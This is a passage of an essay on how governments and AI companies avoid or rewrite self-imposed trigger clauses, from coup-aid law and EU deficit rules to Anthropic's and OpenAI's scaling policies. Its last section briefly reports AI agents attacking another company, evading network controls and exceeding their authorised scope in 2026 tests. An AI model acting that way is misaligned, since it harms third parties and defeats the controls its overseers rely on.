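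In *Anderson v. Griswold* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court called Section 3 self-executing, but only in the sense that Congress need not pass a law first. The judges agreed that somebody still had to determine whether the bar applied to a particular person before it could take effect in practice.

Other states had reached different answers or used different procedures. Maine's secretary of state excluded Trump by her own order. In Arizona, voters had tried to disqualify three other politicians over the same attack, and the state's supreme court had suggested in 2022 that enforcement was up to Congress.

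In March 2024 all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that Colorado could not exclude Trump. They reasoned that states might reach conflicting results about the same candidate based on the same conduct. One state might require stronger proof than another, or refuse to admit a congressional report that another state relied on. States may still apply Section 3 to their own officials, so the ruling left Griffin's removal in place. None of the justices decided whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

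Five of the nine justices went further and held that disqualification from federal office requires legislation by Congress, tailored to the conduct that Section 3 forbids. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court did not need to answer that question. Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson objected more strongly, arguing that the majority had ruled out other ways for federal bodies to enforce the clause.

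| View | Does Section 3 need a statute? | Who decides whether someone engaged in insurrection? |
|---|---|---|
| Chase, 1869 | Yes | Whoever Congress chooses |
| Baude and Paulsen | No | Any official who judges qualifications |
| Colorado Supreme Court, 2023 | No | A state court, under state election law |
| Five US justices, 2024 | Yes, for federal office | Whoever Congress chooses |

The majority relied on Chase's first two steps and on the history of enforcement. It reasoned that disqualification is a severe penalty on particular people and so needs a procedure, which Congress created in 1870. The majority cited Senator Trumbull's remark that the Constitution provided no means of enforcing Section 3. The three justices replied that he had also said the amendment itself prevents a person from holding office, and that his bill merely offered "a more efficient and speedy remedy". Trumbull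 was distinguishing the clause's legal force from its practical effect, and on that reading his remarks support the three justices.

In their best argument, the three justices found it hard to see why the Constitution would require two-thirds of each house to remove a disqualification if a simple majority could nullify it by repealing the enforcing legislation or declining to pass any. If the bar applies without a statute, 146 of the 435 representatives, or 34 of the 100 senators, can keep it in place. If it needs a statute, people who want to enforce it must win a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, while their opponents succeed if Congress does nothing. A president whom the clause might disqualify could veto the law that would enforce it.

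By 2024 little enforcement legislation was left. Congress had long since repealed the 1870 removal procedure. A criminal law against insurrection still bars people convicted under it from office, but a federal prosecutor would have to bring the case, and federal prosecutors ultimately answer to the president.

Trump won the election that November. The University of St. Thomas' *SOL Lawyer Magazine Spring 2024* (2024) reported after the ruling that Baude and Paulsen had not changed their minds about what Section 3 means. They may well be right, but officials now have to follow the Court's reading.

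### Coups that nobody declared

Section 7008 of the annual US foreign aid budget cuts off most direct aid to a government if the military has deposed a "duly elected" leader or played a decisive part in doing so. Aid can resume once the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. The executive branch applies the law, and the response is fixed, but the law does not define "duly elected", set a deadline for a decision, or require anyone to announce whether a coup has happened.

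The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) lists several cases in which officials avoided the finding:

- *Honduras, 2009.* Soldiers arrested the president and sent him into exile. The State Department called this a coup but not a "military coup", because the legislature and courts had endorsed it.
- *Niger, 2010.* The department suggested that the deposed president no longer counted as duly elected, because he had extended his own rule.
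- *Egypt, 2013.* The army deposed an elected president and suspended the constitution. The department never issued a determination either way.
- *Burkina Faso, 2014.* Commanders pressed the president to resign amid protests, and American officials spoke of a "popular uprising".

Egypt is the clearest case. It was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and the Obama administration did not want the coup law to determine the future of that relationship. Officials made no finding on whether a coup had occurred, because saying yes would have stopped the money and saying no would have been absurd. Congress then passed a provision that let aid to Egypt continue, with conditions, despite the coup law.

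When soldiers seized power in Niger again on 26 July 2023, the United States had about 1,000 troops and an important drone base there. The Biden administration paused some aid but did not formally call the event a coup until 10 October, eleven weeks later. Diplomats had a good reason to delay, because they still hoped to restore the elected president and could use the threat of a formal finding as leverage. But the law as written depends on whether a coup has happened, even if negotiations are still under way.

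Officials have made the finding and applied the law to at least eight countries, including Mali, Burma and Thailand. They suspended aid to Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010 without the formal finding, so they were not always avoiding it to spare the new rulers. Avoiding it let them restart some programmes when they chose, without waiting for an elected government.

This suggests that officials have a reason not to start a response that is hard to end. In the concentration game, an official who would rather tolerate a firm than freeze it cannot escape a binding trigger by refusing to impose the freeze. But if she also decides whether the firm has crossed the threshold, she can avoid the freeze by saying that it hasn't or by saying nothing.

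Congress has tried to close some of these gaps. After Honduras it changed the provision's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état", but officials could still argue about whether a leader was duly elected. The law gave them no power to waive the restriction (Congressional Research Service, 2022) until the 2023 budget, when Congress added a waiver for individual programmes in the interest of national security, hoping to make the law's application more consistent and transparent. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to continue maritime security assistance to Gabon after a coup there. The waiver is an improvement because it lets officials admit that a coup has happened and defend an exception openly. Too few cases have arisen since then to tell whether it has made them more willing to declare coups.

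### When a number helps

A numeric threshold leaves an official less discretion than a word like "coup" does, but only if people agree on how to calculate the number. Whoever decides whether a partner's chips count towards the developer's share may thereby decide whether there is a freeze, just as the State Department decided whether aid would continue when it chose between "coup" and "uprising".

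Determining a share of computing power takes more judgment than determining a candidate's age, but less than deciding whether someone engaged in insurrection. Drafters can reduce the need for judgment by writing the counting rules before anyone knows whom they will favour. But they can't anticipate every kind of contract, and a developer facing a freeze has far more reason to look for an ambiguity than a presidential candidate has to dispute a date of birth.

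The finding therefore needs its own rules, and a useful one is a deadline with a default. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider a time limit for coup determinations. The limit would constrain officials most if aid stopped whenever they missed it. Under such a rule, the State Department could not have kept aid to Egypt flowing by staying silent. It could still have declared that no coup had occurred, but it would have had to make an official statement that was widely known to be false. Similarly, the developer's freeze could begin thirty days after a reading above 40% unless the regulator publishes a finding that the reading is wrong. Any procedure for the developer to rebut the reading would also need a time limit, or the developer could use it to delay the freeze.

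Another option is to let outsiders demand a finding but have a single body make it. Private citizens started the New Mexico case, so no official could block it by doing nothing, and one court decided it. The coup law gives outsiders no similar way to force an answer, while Baude and Paulsen's reading of Section 3 lets many officials decide separately and perhaps inconsistently. A rival developer or a customer could similarly have the right to ask one named court whether the leading developer's share exceeds 40%. The court would need the underlying purchase and rental records, because otherwise it could only repeat the monitor's figure or the developer's.

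## How governments suspend the fiscal rules that bind them

Under the European Union's fiscal rules, the finance ministers of the other member states decide whether a government has borrowed too much, often while their own budgets are close to the limit. The rules have therefore been a decades-long test of how well a trigger works when the governments it applies to also control the response.

### Two limits and a procedure

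EU countries are supposed to keep their yearly budget deficit within 3% of GDP and their public debt within 60%, or at least to be reducing a larger debt at a satisfactory pace. The two figures fit together. If a government runs the same deficit every year, then in the long run

debt ratio ≈ deficit ratio / growth rate of GDP in money terms

When governments agreed the limits in 1991, nominal growth of 5% a year was normal. At that rate, a constant deficit of 3% of GDP eventually brings debt to about 60% of GDP. At 3% growth, the same deficit brings it to about 100%.

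The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added a procedure with deadlines. Germany was its main advocate, according to Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. In a currency union, a government that borrows too much passes part of the cost on to the others, and supporters of the Pact feared that countries would relax once they had joined the euro. In 2003 the procedure worked like this:

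1. The European Commission reports on the deficit and recommends a decision.
2. The Council of finance ministers decides whether the deficit is excessive. If it is, the country gets at most four months to act and normally has to correct the deficit by the following year.
3. If the country does not act, the Council formally finds that it has taken no effective action.
4. Within a month, the Council gives the country notice to take specific measures.
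5. Within another two months, the Council imposes sanctions, normally starting with an interest-free deposit that turns into a fine after two years.

The procedure used a numerical indicator and a strict timetable, but any action required a vote. Larger countries had more votes, and each of the last three steps needed two-thirds of the votes, excluding those of the country concerned.

### France and Germany in 2003

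The Council found Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in June. That autumn the Commission concluded that neither country had done enough. It recommended that the Council give both notice to cut their deficits below 3% of GDP by 2005. In 2004 France would have to improve its budget balance by 1% of GDP and Germany by 0.8%, after adjusting for the state of the economy.

On 25 November the ministers voted on these recommendations and passed none of them. Dutzler and Hable blame mutual support between the countries already accused and those that expected to be next. The weighting of votes also made it easier to block them. In the vote on giving Germany notice, France and Italy held 20 of the other eleven euro countries' 60 votes, so they needed only one ally to block it.

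The ministers then adopted "conclusions" that put both procedures on hold as long as France and Germany kept their promises to bring their deficits below 3% of GDP by 2005 and to improve their 2004 budgets by 0.8% and 0.6% of GDP respectively. Each improvement was only 0.2 points less than the Commission had asked for. The main effect of the conclusions was to avoid the binding notice, the last step before sanctions.

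The Commission sued, and in *Commission v Council* (case C-27/04, 2004) the European Court of Justice annulled the Council's conclusions putting the procedures on hold. The Pact allowed a hold only if the country was complying with the Council's recommendations or notice. The Council could not accept the countries' own promises instead, and it could change its recommendations only if the Commission proposed it.

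But the judges refused to annul the failed votes. They reasoned that a failed vote produces no decision, and that no law treated the Council's silence as a decision once a deadline had passed. The Commission could try suing the Council for failing to act, but the judges did not say whether it would win.

The ministers therefore could not lawfully vote to suspend the procedure, but they could stop it by failing to agree. The journalist Tim King noticed this at once, writing in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (2004) that the Council appeared free to ignore the Commission's recommendations.

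### The rewrite of 2005

The Commission took no further steps against the two countries that year, and in 2005 the governments rewrote the Pact. A recession had normally excused a deficit only if GDP fell by at least 2% in a year, but under the new rules any fall could count, as could a long period of weak growth. Ministers also had to consider "other relevant factors", such as public investment, pension reform and the cost of unifying Europe. Countries got six months to act instead of four, and the Council could extend deadlines if the economy unexpectedly got worse.

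Some of these changes were sensible, since the old definition of a recession would have excluded most recessions. They also made sanctions less likely for the governments that wrote them. Germany missed its 2005 target, and in March 2006 the Council gave it notice to correct its deficit by 2007. The deficit fell below 3% of GDP in 2006, so the Council never had to consider a fine.

### A vote in reverse

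In 2003 a minority of ministers could block a sanction, but after the euro crisis began, governments tried to make sanctions almost automatic. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days, so a minority can now uphold it.

The reverse vote applies to only part of the procedure. Ministers still have to find, by an ordinary vote, that the country has taken no effective action. The Commission then has to recommend a fine, and it can recommend a lower one if the country gives good reasons.

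Spain and Portugal both ran deficits above 4% of GDP in 2015, and in July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action to correct its deficit. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP, about €2 billion for Spain. Both countries asked for leniency, the Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers let this stand. Under the reverse vote, ministers would have needed a qualified majority to impose a real fine, so most of the discretion had moved from the Council to the Commission.

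The EU had fined Spain about €19 million a year earlier because the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending. It fined Austria in 2018 for misreporting in Salzburg. Ministers seem more willing to punish misreporting than a large deficit, perhaps because few of them expect to be accused of it themselves.

### Suspension under the rules

The 2020 suspension was different because the rules provided for it. The 2011 reforms had added a *general escape clause* for a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU. It let countries depart from their required budget plans if this did not endanger their finances in the medium term. Ministers agreed in March 2020 that the pandemic met the condition, and the clause stayed active until the end of 2023.

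This was an open decision that applied to every country and had a stated reason. Its weakness was that the law set no end date. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission extended it for a year longer than it had expected. Under a further reform in 2024, each activation lasts a year unless ministers renew it.

A *national* escape clause also covers a single country in exceptional circumstances beyond its control. In 2025 the Commission invited all members to use it for defence, allowing extra defence spending of up to 1.5% of GDP (UNN's *The EU threatened Germany and France with sanctions over excessive budget deficits*). By November 2026, 19 of the 27 countries had activated it (Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*). When most countries use an exception for several years, it is close to a change in the rule. By then the Commission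 had also extended limited flexibility to investment that reduces dependence on fossil fuels (Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*).

### Germany's debt brake

Germany has a stricter rule of its own. Since 2009 its constitution has limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend this "debt brake" by majority vote in an emergency, and did so during the pandemic. The government then tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court found that this violated the debt brake, and the ruling contributed to the collapse of the governing coalition a year later.

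In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution to loosen the debt brake. Defence and related spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the borrowing limit, and a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects is also exempt. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the brake. The amendment needed two-thirds of the votes, and parties likely to oppose it had just won more than a third of the seats in the next parliament, so Merz and his allies passed it in the outgoing one.

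Requiring a two-thirds majority to change a fiscal rule is about as strong a commitment as a democracy normally makes. The requirement limited German borrowing for years, and governments that wanted to borrow more had to look for ways around it, but it could not prevent a change once the main parties agreed on one.

### The position in late 2026

Germany's extra borrowing has taken it above the EU's 3% limit. The table shows how the Commission treated four countries on 24 November 2026.

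| Country | Deficit, % of GDP | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1 (2026 forecast) | No procedure for now |
| Bulgaria | 5.0 (2026 forecast) | Asks ministers to find no effective action |
| Romania | 6.0 (2026 forecast) | Procedure stays on hold |
| Italy | 3.1 (2025) | Procedure stays on hold |

Ten countries are in a deficit procedure, and the Commission put eight of the procedures on hold, including France's, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*. A procedure on hold remains open, and the country still has to follow the Council's recommendations. The Commission proposed the next step only for Bulgaria and Hungary.

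Germany avoided a deficit procedure in two steps. The defence clause reduced the deficit counted under the rules from 4.1% to 3.3%, and the Commission then excused the remaining 0.3 points above the 3% limit because the excess was small and the forecast uncertain. An official quoted in Libero Quotidiano's *Ue, la Germania sfora sul deficit* added that German deficits often turn out smaller than planned, and that a country already in a procedure cannot use the defence clause to leave it. The Commission will review Germany's case again in the spring. A year earlier, it had opened no procedure because it attributed all of Germany's excess to military spending.

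Bulgaria entered its procedure in July 2026, when its forecast deficit was also 4.1%. Government spending grew by 10.7% in 2026, against a limit of 4.2%, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria*. Public debt was 29.9% of GDP at the end of 2025, less than half the EU limit.

Ministers are due to vote on Bulgaria on 11 December. Fakti.bg's *Tsvetelina Petkova to Rumen Radev* explains that the Commission will recommend a fine only after the ministers' finding and a change to the regulation, by January 2027 at the latest, although some reports describe the December vote as a vote on the fine. The fine could be up to 0.02% of GDP, or about €25 million, and would be the first for breaking the deficit limit. Its rate is a tenth of the one Spain and Portugal faced, which makes it much easier to impose. Hungary does not use the euro, so it faces no fine, but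 it could lose some EU funds (UA.News' *European Commission threatens Bulgaria with €23m fine*).

### Automatic cuts in the United States

In 1985, the US Congress tried to make spending cuts automatic, without the need for a vote. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the maximum by more than $10 billion, the president had to order cuts across the board, half from defence and half from other programmes, though Social Security and some other programmes were exempt. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, determined the size of the cuts, and the president could not change them.

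In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck this mechanism down, holding that the Comptroller General may not exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. Congress had wanted an official independent of the president because it did not trust the president's budget office to make honest forecasts. In 1987 it gave the job to that office anyway and raised the deficit targets.

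| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit exceeded the target every year, yet only small cuts ever took effect. Under the law, cuts depended on the deficit forecast at the start of the year rather than the actual deficit, so an optimistic forecast was enough to avoid them. Congress also moved a military payday from one fiscal year into another. In 1990, with a recession starting, honest forecasts implied cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress and the president agreed on a new budget law instead and in effect abandoned the targets.

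That law introduced a pay-as-you-go rule. The rule lapsed in 2002, and Congress revived it in 2010. The president's budget office adds up the cost of new laws that cut taxes or expand benefit programmes. If these laws increase the deficit on balance, the president must order cuts in other programmes, including a cut of up to 4% to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people.

No such cuts have ever happened. Congress cancelled those due after the tax cuts of 2017 and repeatedly postponed those due after the pandemic spending of 2021. In November 2025, the law that ended a government shutdown also cancelled the cuts that would have followed that year's tax act. Each time, Congress put the provision in a larger bill that had to pass. Few voters notice a paragraph in a spending bill, so Congress took almost no political risk with each override.

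Automatic cuts did take effect in March 2013, when a different law removed about $85 billion from the budget. Congress had designed those cuts in 2011 to be so unpleasant that the two parties would agree on something better, but they did not. Later deals softened the cuts for most programmes. Automatic cuts therefore work best when politicians are deadlocked. The parties have not been deadlocked over cuts under the pay-as-you-go rule, because neither has wanted to be responsible for cutting Medicare.

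### Six ways out

These cases show six routes by which governments avoid a triggered response.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Do not declare the breach | The failed votes on France and Germany, 2003 |
| Change the measure | Optimistic forecasts under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings |
| Vote to suspend | Congress's cancelling of pay-as-you-go cuts |
| Invoke a clause | The general escape clause, 2020–2023 |
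| Rewrite the rule | The Pact in 2005, the debt brake in 2025 |
| Ignore it | Romania, above 3% every year since 2019 |

When one route closes, governments tend to use another. The reverse vote stopped a minority of ministers from blocking fines, and the Commission then set the fines at zero. The Constitutional Court stopped the German government from moving money between funds, and parliament amended the constitution sixteen months later. Someone drafting a freeze for the developer at 41% therefore has to consider all six routes together. Closing only the escape clause could push officials towards a less visible route, such as a low estimate from the monitor.

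### Do broken rules still restrain?

Governments often break the EU's fiscal rules. Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, compiled a database of compliance with the Pact's four main rules from 1998 to 2019. Averaged over countries, years and rules, compliance was a little over half. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* continues the series to 2025. It counts a country as complying with the deficit rule if its deficit is at most 3% of GDP, or exceeds that by no more than half a percentage point for a single year.

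By design, these figures do not account for legal exceptions. A 9% deficit in 2020 counts as a breach even though the escape clause allowed it, so the database measures how often governments kept their budgets within the limits rather than how often they broke the rules.

Rules may still restrain governments that break them. The economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter found in 2015 that European countries met their own national fiscal rules only about half the time, but that their budgets moved towards the limits after a rule came in. In 2018 Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found that the 3% limit drew countries' deficits towards it, making both very large deficits and surpluses rarer.

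It is hard to know how much of this the rules caused, because countries that dislike deficits are also more likely to adopt rules against them. Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that the estimated effect shrinks when researchers try to correct for this. The evidence supports a modest effect. Through the magnet effect, a 40% threshold might also encourage developers well below it to grow towards it.

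### Do powerful states escape more often?

Favouritism in enforcing the EU's deficit limit is difficult to test because no country has yet paid a fine for its deficit, but there is certainly evidence of it. France's deficit has exceeded the limit of 3% of GDP in most years since 2002. When a journalist asked Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker in 2016 why France kept getting more time, he answered "because it is France". Bulgaria, with one of the EU's smallest economies, may now be the first to pay a fine. Its prime minister calls this unfair because other countries are also failing to reduce their deficits, although he describes the reasons for the proposed fine as procedural, not political (The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026)).

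Less powerful countries have also avoided procedures or sanctions. Portugal paid no fine in 2016. Romania has faced no sanction, although it has been in a procedure since April 2020 and had a deficit of 7.8% in 2025, according to Prompt Media's *Bruxellesul pune pe pauză procedura de deficit excesiv pentru România* (2026). Lithuania, like Germany, avoided a procedure in November 2026. Italy, although it is the euro area's third-largest economy, stayed in its procedure because its 2025 deficit was 3.1% rather than 3.0% (Euractiv's *Italien bleibt in der Haushaltszwangsjacke der EU gefangen*).

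Bulgaria is smaller than Germany, but it also overshot its spending limit by 2.3% of GDP, while Germany's unexplained excess was 0.3%. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible, called Bulgaria and Hungary "particularly serious cases of non-compliance" (BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance*).

On this evidence, larger countries have more ways to escape the rules, though size is neither necessary nor sufficient. Any government can ask for leniency or run a deficit and wait. Only a few can nearly block a vote with one ally, as France and Italy could in 2003, or get the Pact rewritten. A leading AI developer would resemble France more than Portugal, particularly if the government that administers the freeze depends on the developer's models.

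### When suspension was good policy

Many of these suspensions were defensible. It would have made little sense to force governments to cut spending in 2020, when they had closed much of the economy themselves. Germany's economy was shrinking slightly in 2003, and the Commission did not dispute in court that there were economic reasons to give France and Germany more time, but it objected to the method. Portugal's deficit fell below 3% in 2016 and Spain's in 2018 without any fine. American cuts of $80 billion in 1990 would have deepened a recession.

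The EU's own advisers disagree about how strictly to apply the rules. The Network of EU IFIs (2021), a group of independent budget watchdogs, listed weak compliance among the main problems, but also complained that the rules were too complex and made booms and recessions worse. In March 2026 the European Fiscal Board criticised the Commission for applying the rules too mechanically (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*).

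Governments with good reasons to relax a fiscal rule do not have to improvise a suspension. In 2003 the Council could lawfully have adopted new recommendations with a later deadline if the Commission had proposed them. The Council told the judges that it could not do so because the Commission made no such proposal. A clause for weak growth would have helped both sides, and the governments wrote one in 2005.

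Leniency over a deficit is also easier to correct than leniency towards a developer that is entrenching itself, because a government that borrows too much one year can borrow less the next, as Portugal did.

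## Trigger clauses that AI companies wrote for themselves

Several AI developers have published commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that", some about dangerous models and others about power and profit. A company can usually rewrite its own commitments with a board vote, whereas European governments needed one another's agreement to rewrite their fiscal rules.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

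Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In a later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it:

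1. It would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.
2. If it could not do so at once, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance.
3. If those were not possible either, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Until its security met the stricter standard, Anthropic would also pause training of any model at least as capable.

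Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, also a member of staff, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections.

The policy did change the company's behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the weapons threshold. But that same month, just before it had to meet the security standard, it relaxed the standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Its reasoning was plausible, since the main danger came from large numbers of users and few employees could steal a model. Still, Rost (2026),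 in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that no outside body could object or demand a justification.

The condition for a pause never arose, and version 3.0 removed the pledge in February 2026.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it had no strong evidence that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had not responded to the danger as Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

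In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, describe another problem. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it into expensive safeguards or a pause. American officials had the same incentive when they avoided declaring that a coup had taken place.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that a company that will not keep a promise should admit it, but argues that people had relied on Anthropic's. He quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the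 company should still answer for breaking its word.

The footnote, which had always made the pledge conditional, only partly justifies the new policy. It covered the case where a rival reached a dangerous threshold first and Anthropic would add little to the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic may be the first to cross such a threshold.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to see it as honest, and better than a promise to pause that they doubted Anthropic would ever have kept. They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a published report admitting high risk will not have the same effect.

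### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes delay depend on competitors. Under one clause, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can replace its entire research staff at reasonable cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, and if it also has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match this. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A second clause requires Anthropic to match its competitors' safeguards if they can all make such an argument.

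The first clause is unusually relevant to concentrated power because it applies to a company that is far ahead. Anthropic says the underlying threshold is meant to cover research that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. But Anthropic decides whether it has a lead, and the clause doesn't apply if the evidence is unclear.

The company has revised the policy four times since February, twice changing how it defines the research threshold. Other revisions strengthened outside checks. In April, the company let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The board can still amend the policy without the trust's consent.

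### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

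Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to downgrade mandatory testing for whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI does not appear to have announced using the clause.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which did not require the rival to have released anything. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, and the clause ties its safeguards to those of the least careful company. If several developers adopted the same clause, one company's reckless release could let all of them lower their standards to just above that company's.

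### Promises about power and profit

Other clauses deal more directly with who would control advanced AI and who would profit from it. Several depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Clause | Trigger | Who declares it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Stop competing and help the rival |
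| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 | Investors' returns reach a fixed multiple | Nobody, since it is arithmetic | The rest goes to OpenAI's nonprofit |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, 2019 | OpenAI attains AGI | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI |
| Windfall Clause, proposed 2020 | Profits exceed a share of world output | The company's accounts | Donate part of the profits |

OpenAI's charter suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. In April 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead, so it is reasonable to ask whether one has. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI, not safe enough, or not ahead, and nobody outside the company can require it to answer.

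OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025, when its nonprofit received about 26% of the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

The change's effect on the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the cap would have limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company ends up worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion under the new arrangement (ignoring later changes to its stake) and would have got nothing under the old one. If the company ends up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The nonprofit therefore loses most if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

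OpenAI could not make this change entirely alone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the restructuring. Their review led OpenAI to drop a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it did not preserve the cap.

The AGI clause in OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board decide when the company had attained AGI, even though declaring it would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. *The Information* reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, as AI systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to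 Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so declaring AGI would have little commercial effect.

Microsoft could insist on an independent panel because it was a party to the contract and had a great deal to lose. The public also had an interest in preventing one corporation from controlling AGI, but it took no part in the negotiations, and the two companies could trade that protection away.

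**The Windfall Clause.** O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) as a legally binding promise that companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would succeed. In their illustrative version, a company donates nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $3 trillion would owe

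1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $1.8 trillion ≈ $371 billion

or about 12% of its profits. Signing early is cheap, because such profits are unlikely for any one company. A contract with outside beneficiaries would also be harder to amend than a company policy. But no leading developer is known to have signed one, and a company that earned several per cent of world output might be powerful enough to avoid paying. Even if it paid, it would keep most of the money and all of its AI systems.

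### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also held back when no clause required it. The table sorts OpenAI's main decisions in August and September 2026 by what prompted them, as far as the company's statements and press reports show.

| Decision | Basis |
|---|---|
| Pause internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Written threshold, which OpenAI could not rule out reaching |
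| Pause some training for two weeks | Judgment, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face |
| Limit access to Astra's cyber functions | Written threshold |
| Pause training and tool use for its most capable models | Judgment, after an agent evaded network controls |
| Shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgment, after the model exceeded its authorised scope in tests |

OpenAI's 2025 framework set a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, roughly the ability to break into many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI was supposed to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A commentary from that year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and, as Axios reported, limited its full cyber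 capabilities to a small group of testers. It began releasing a restricted version two days later. The threshold therefore led to restrictions, but OpenAI had left itself free to decide much of what they would be.

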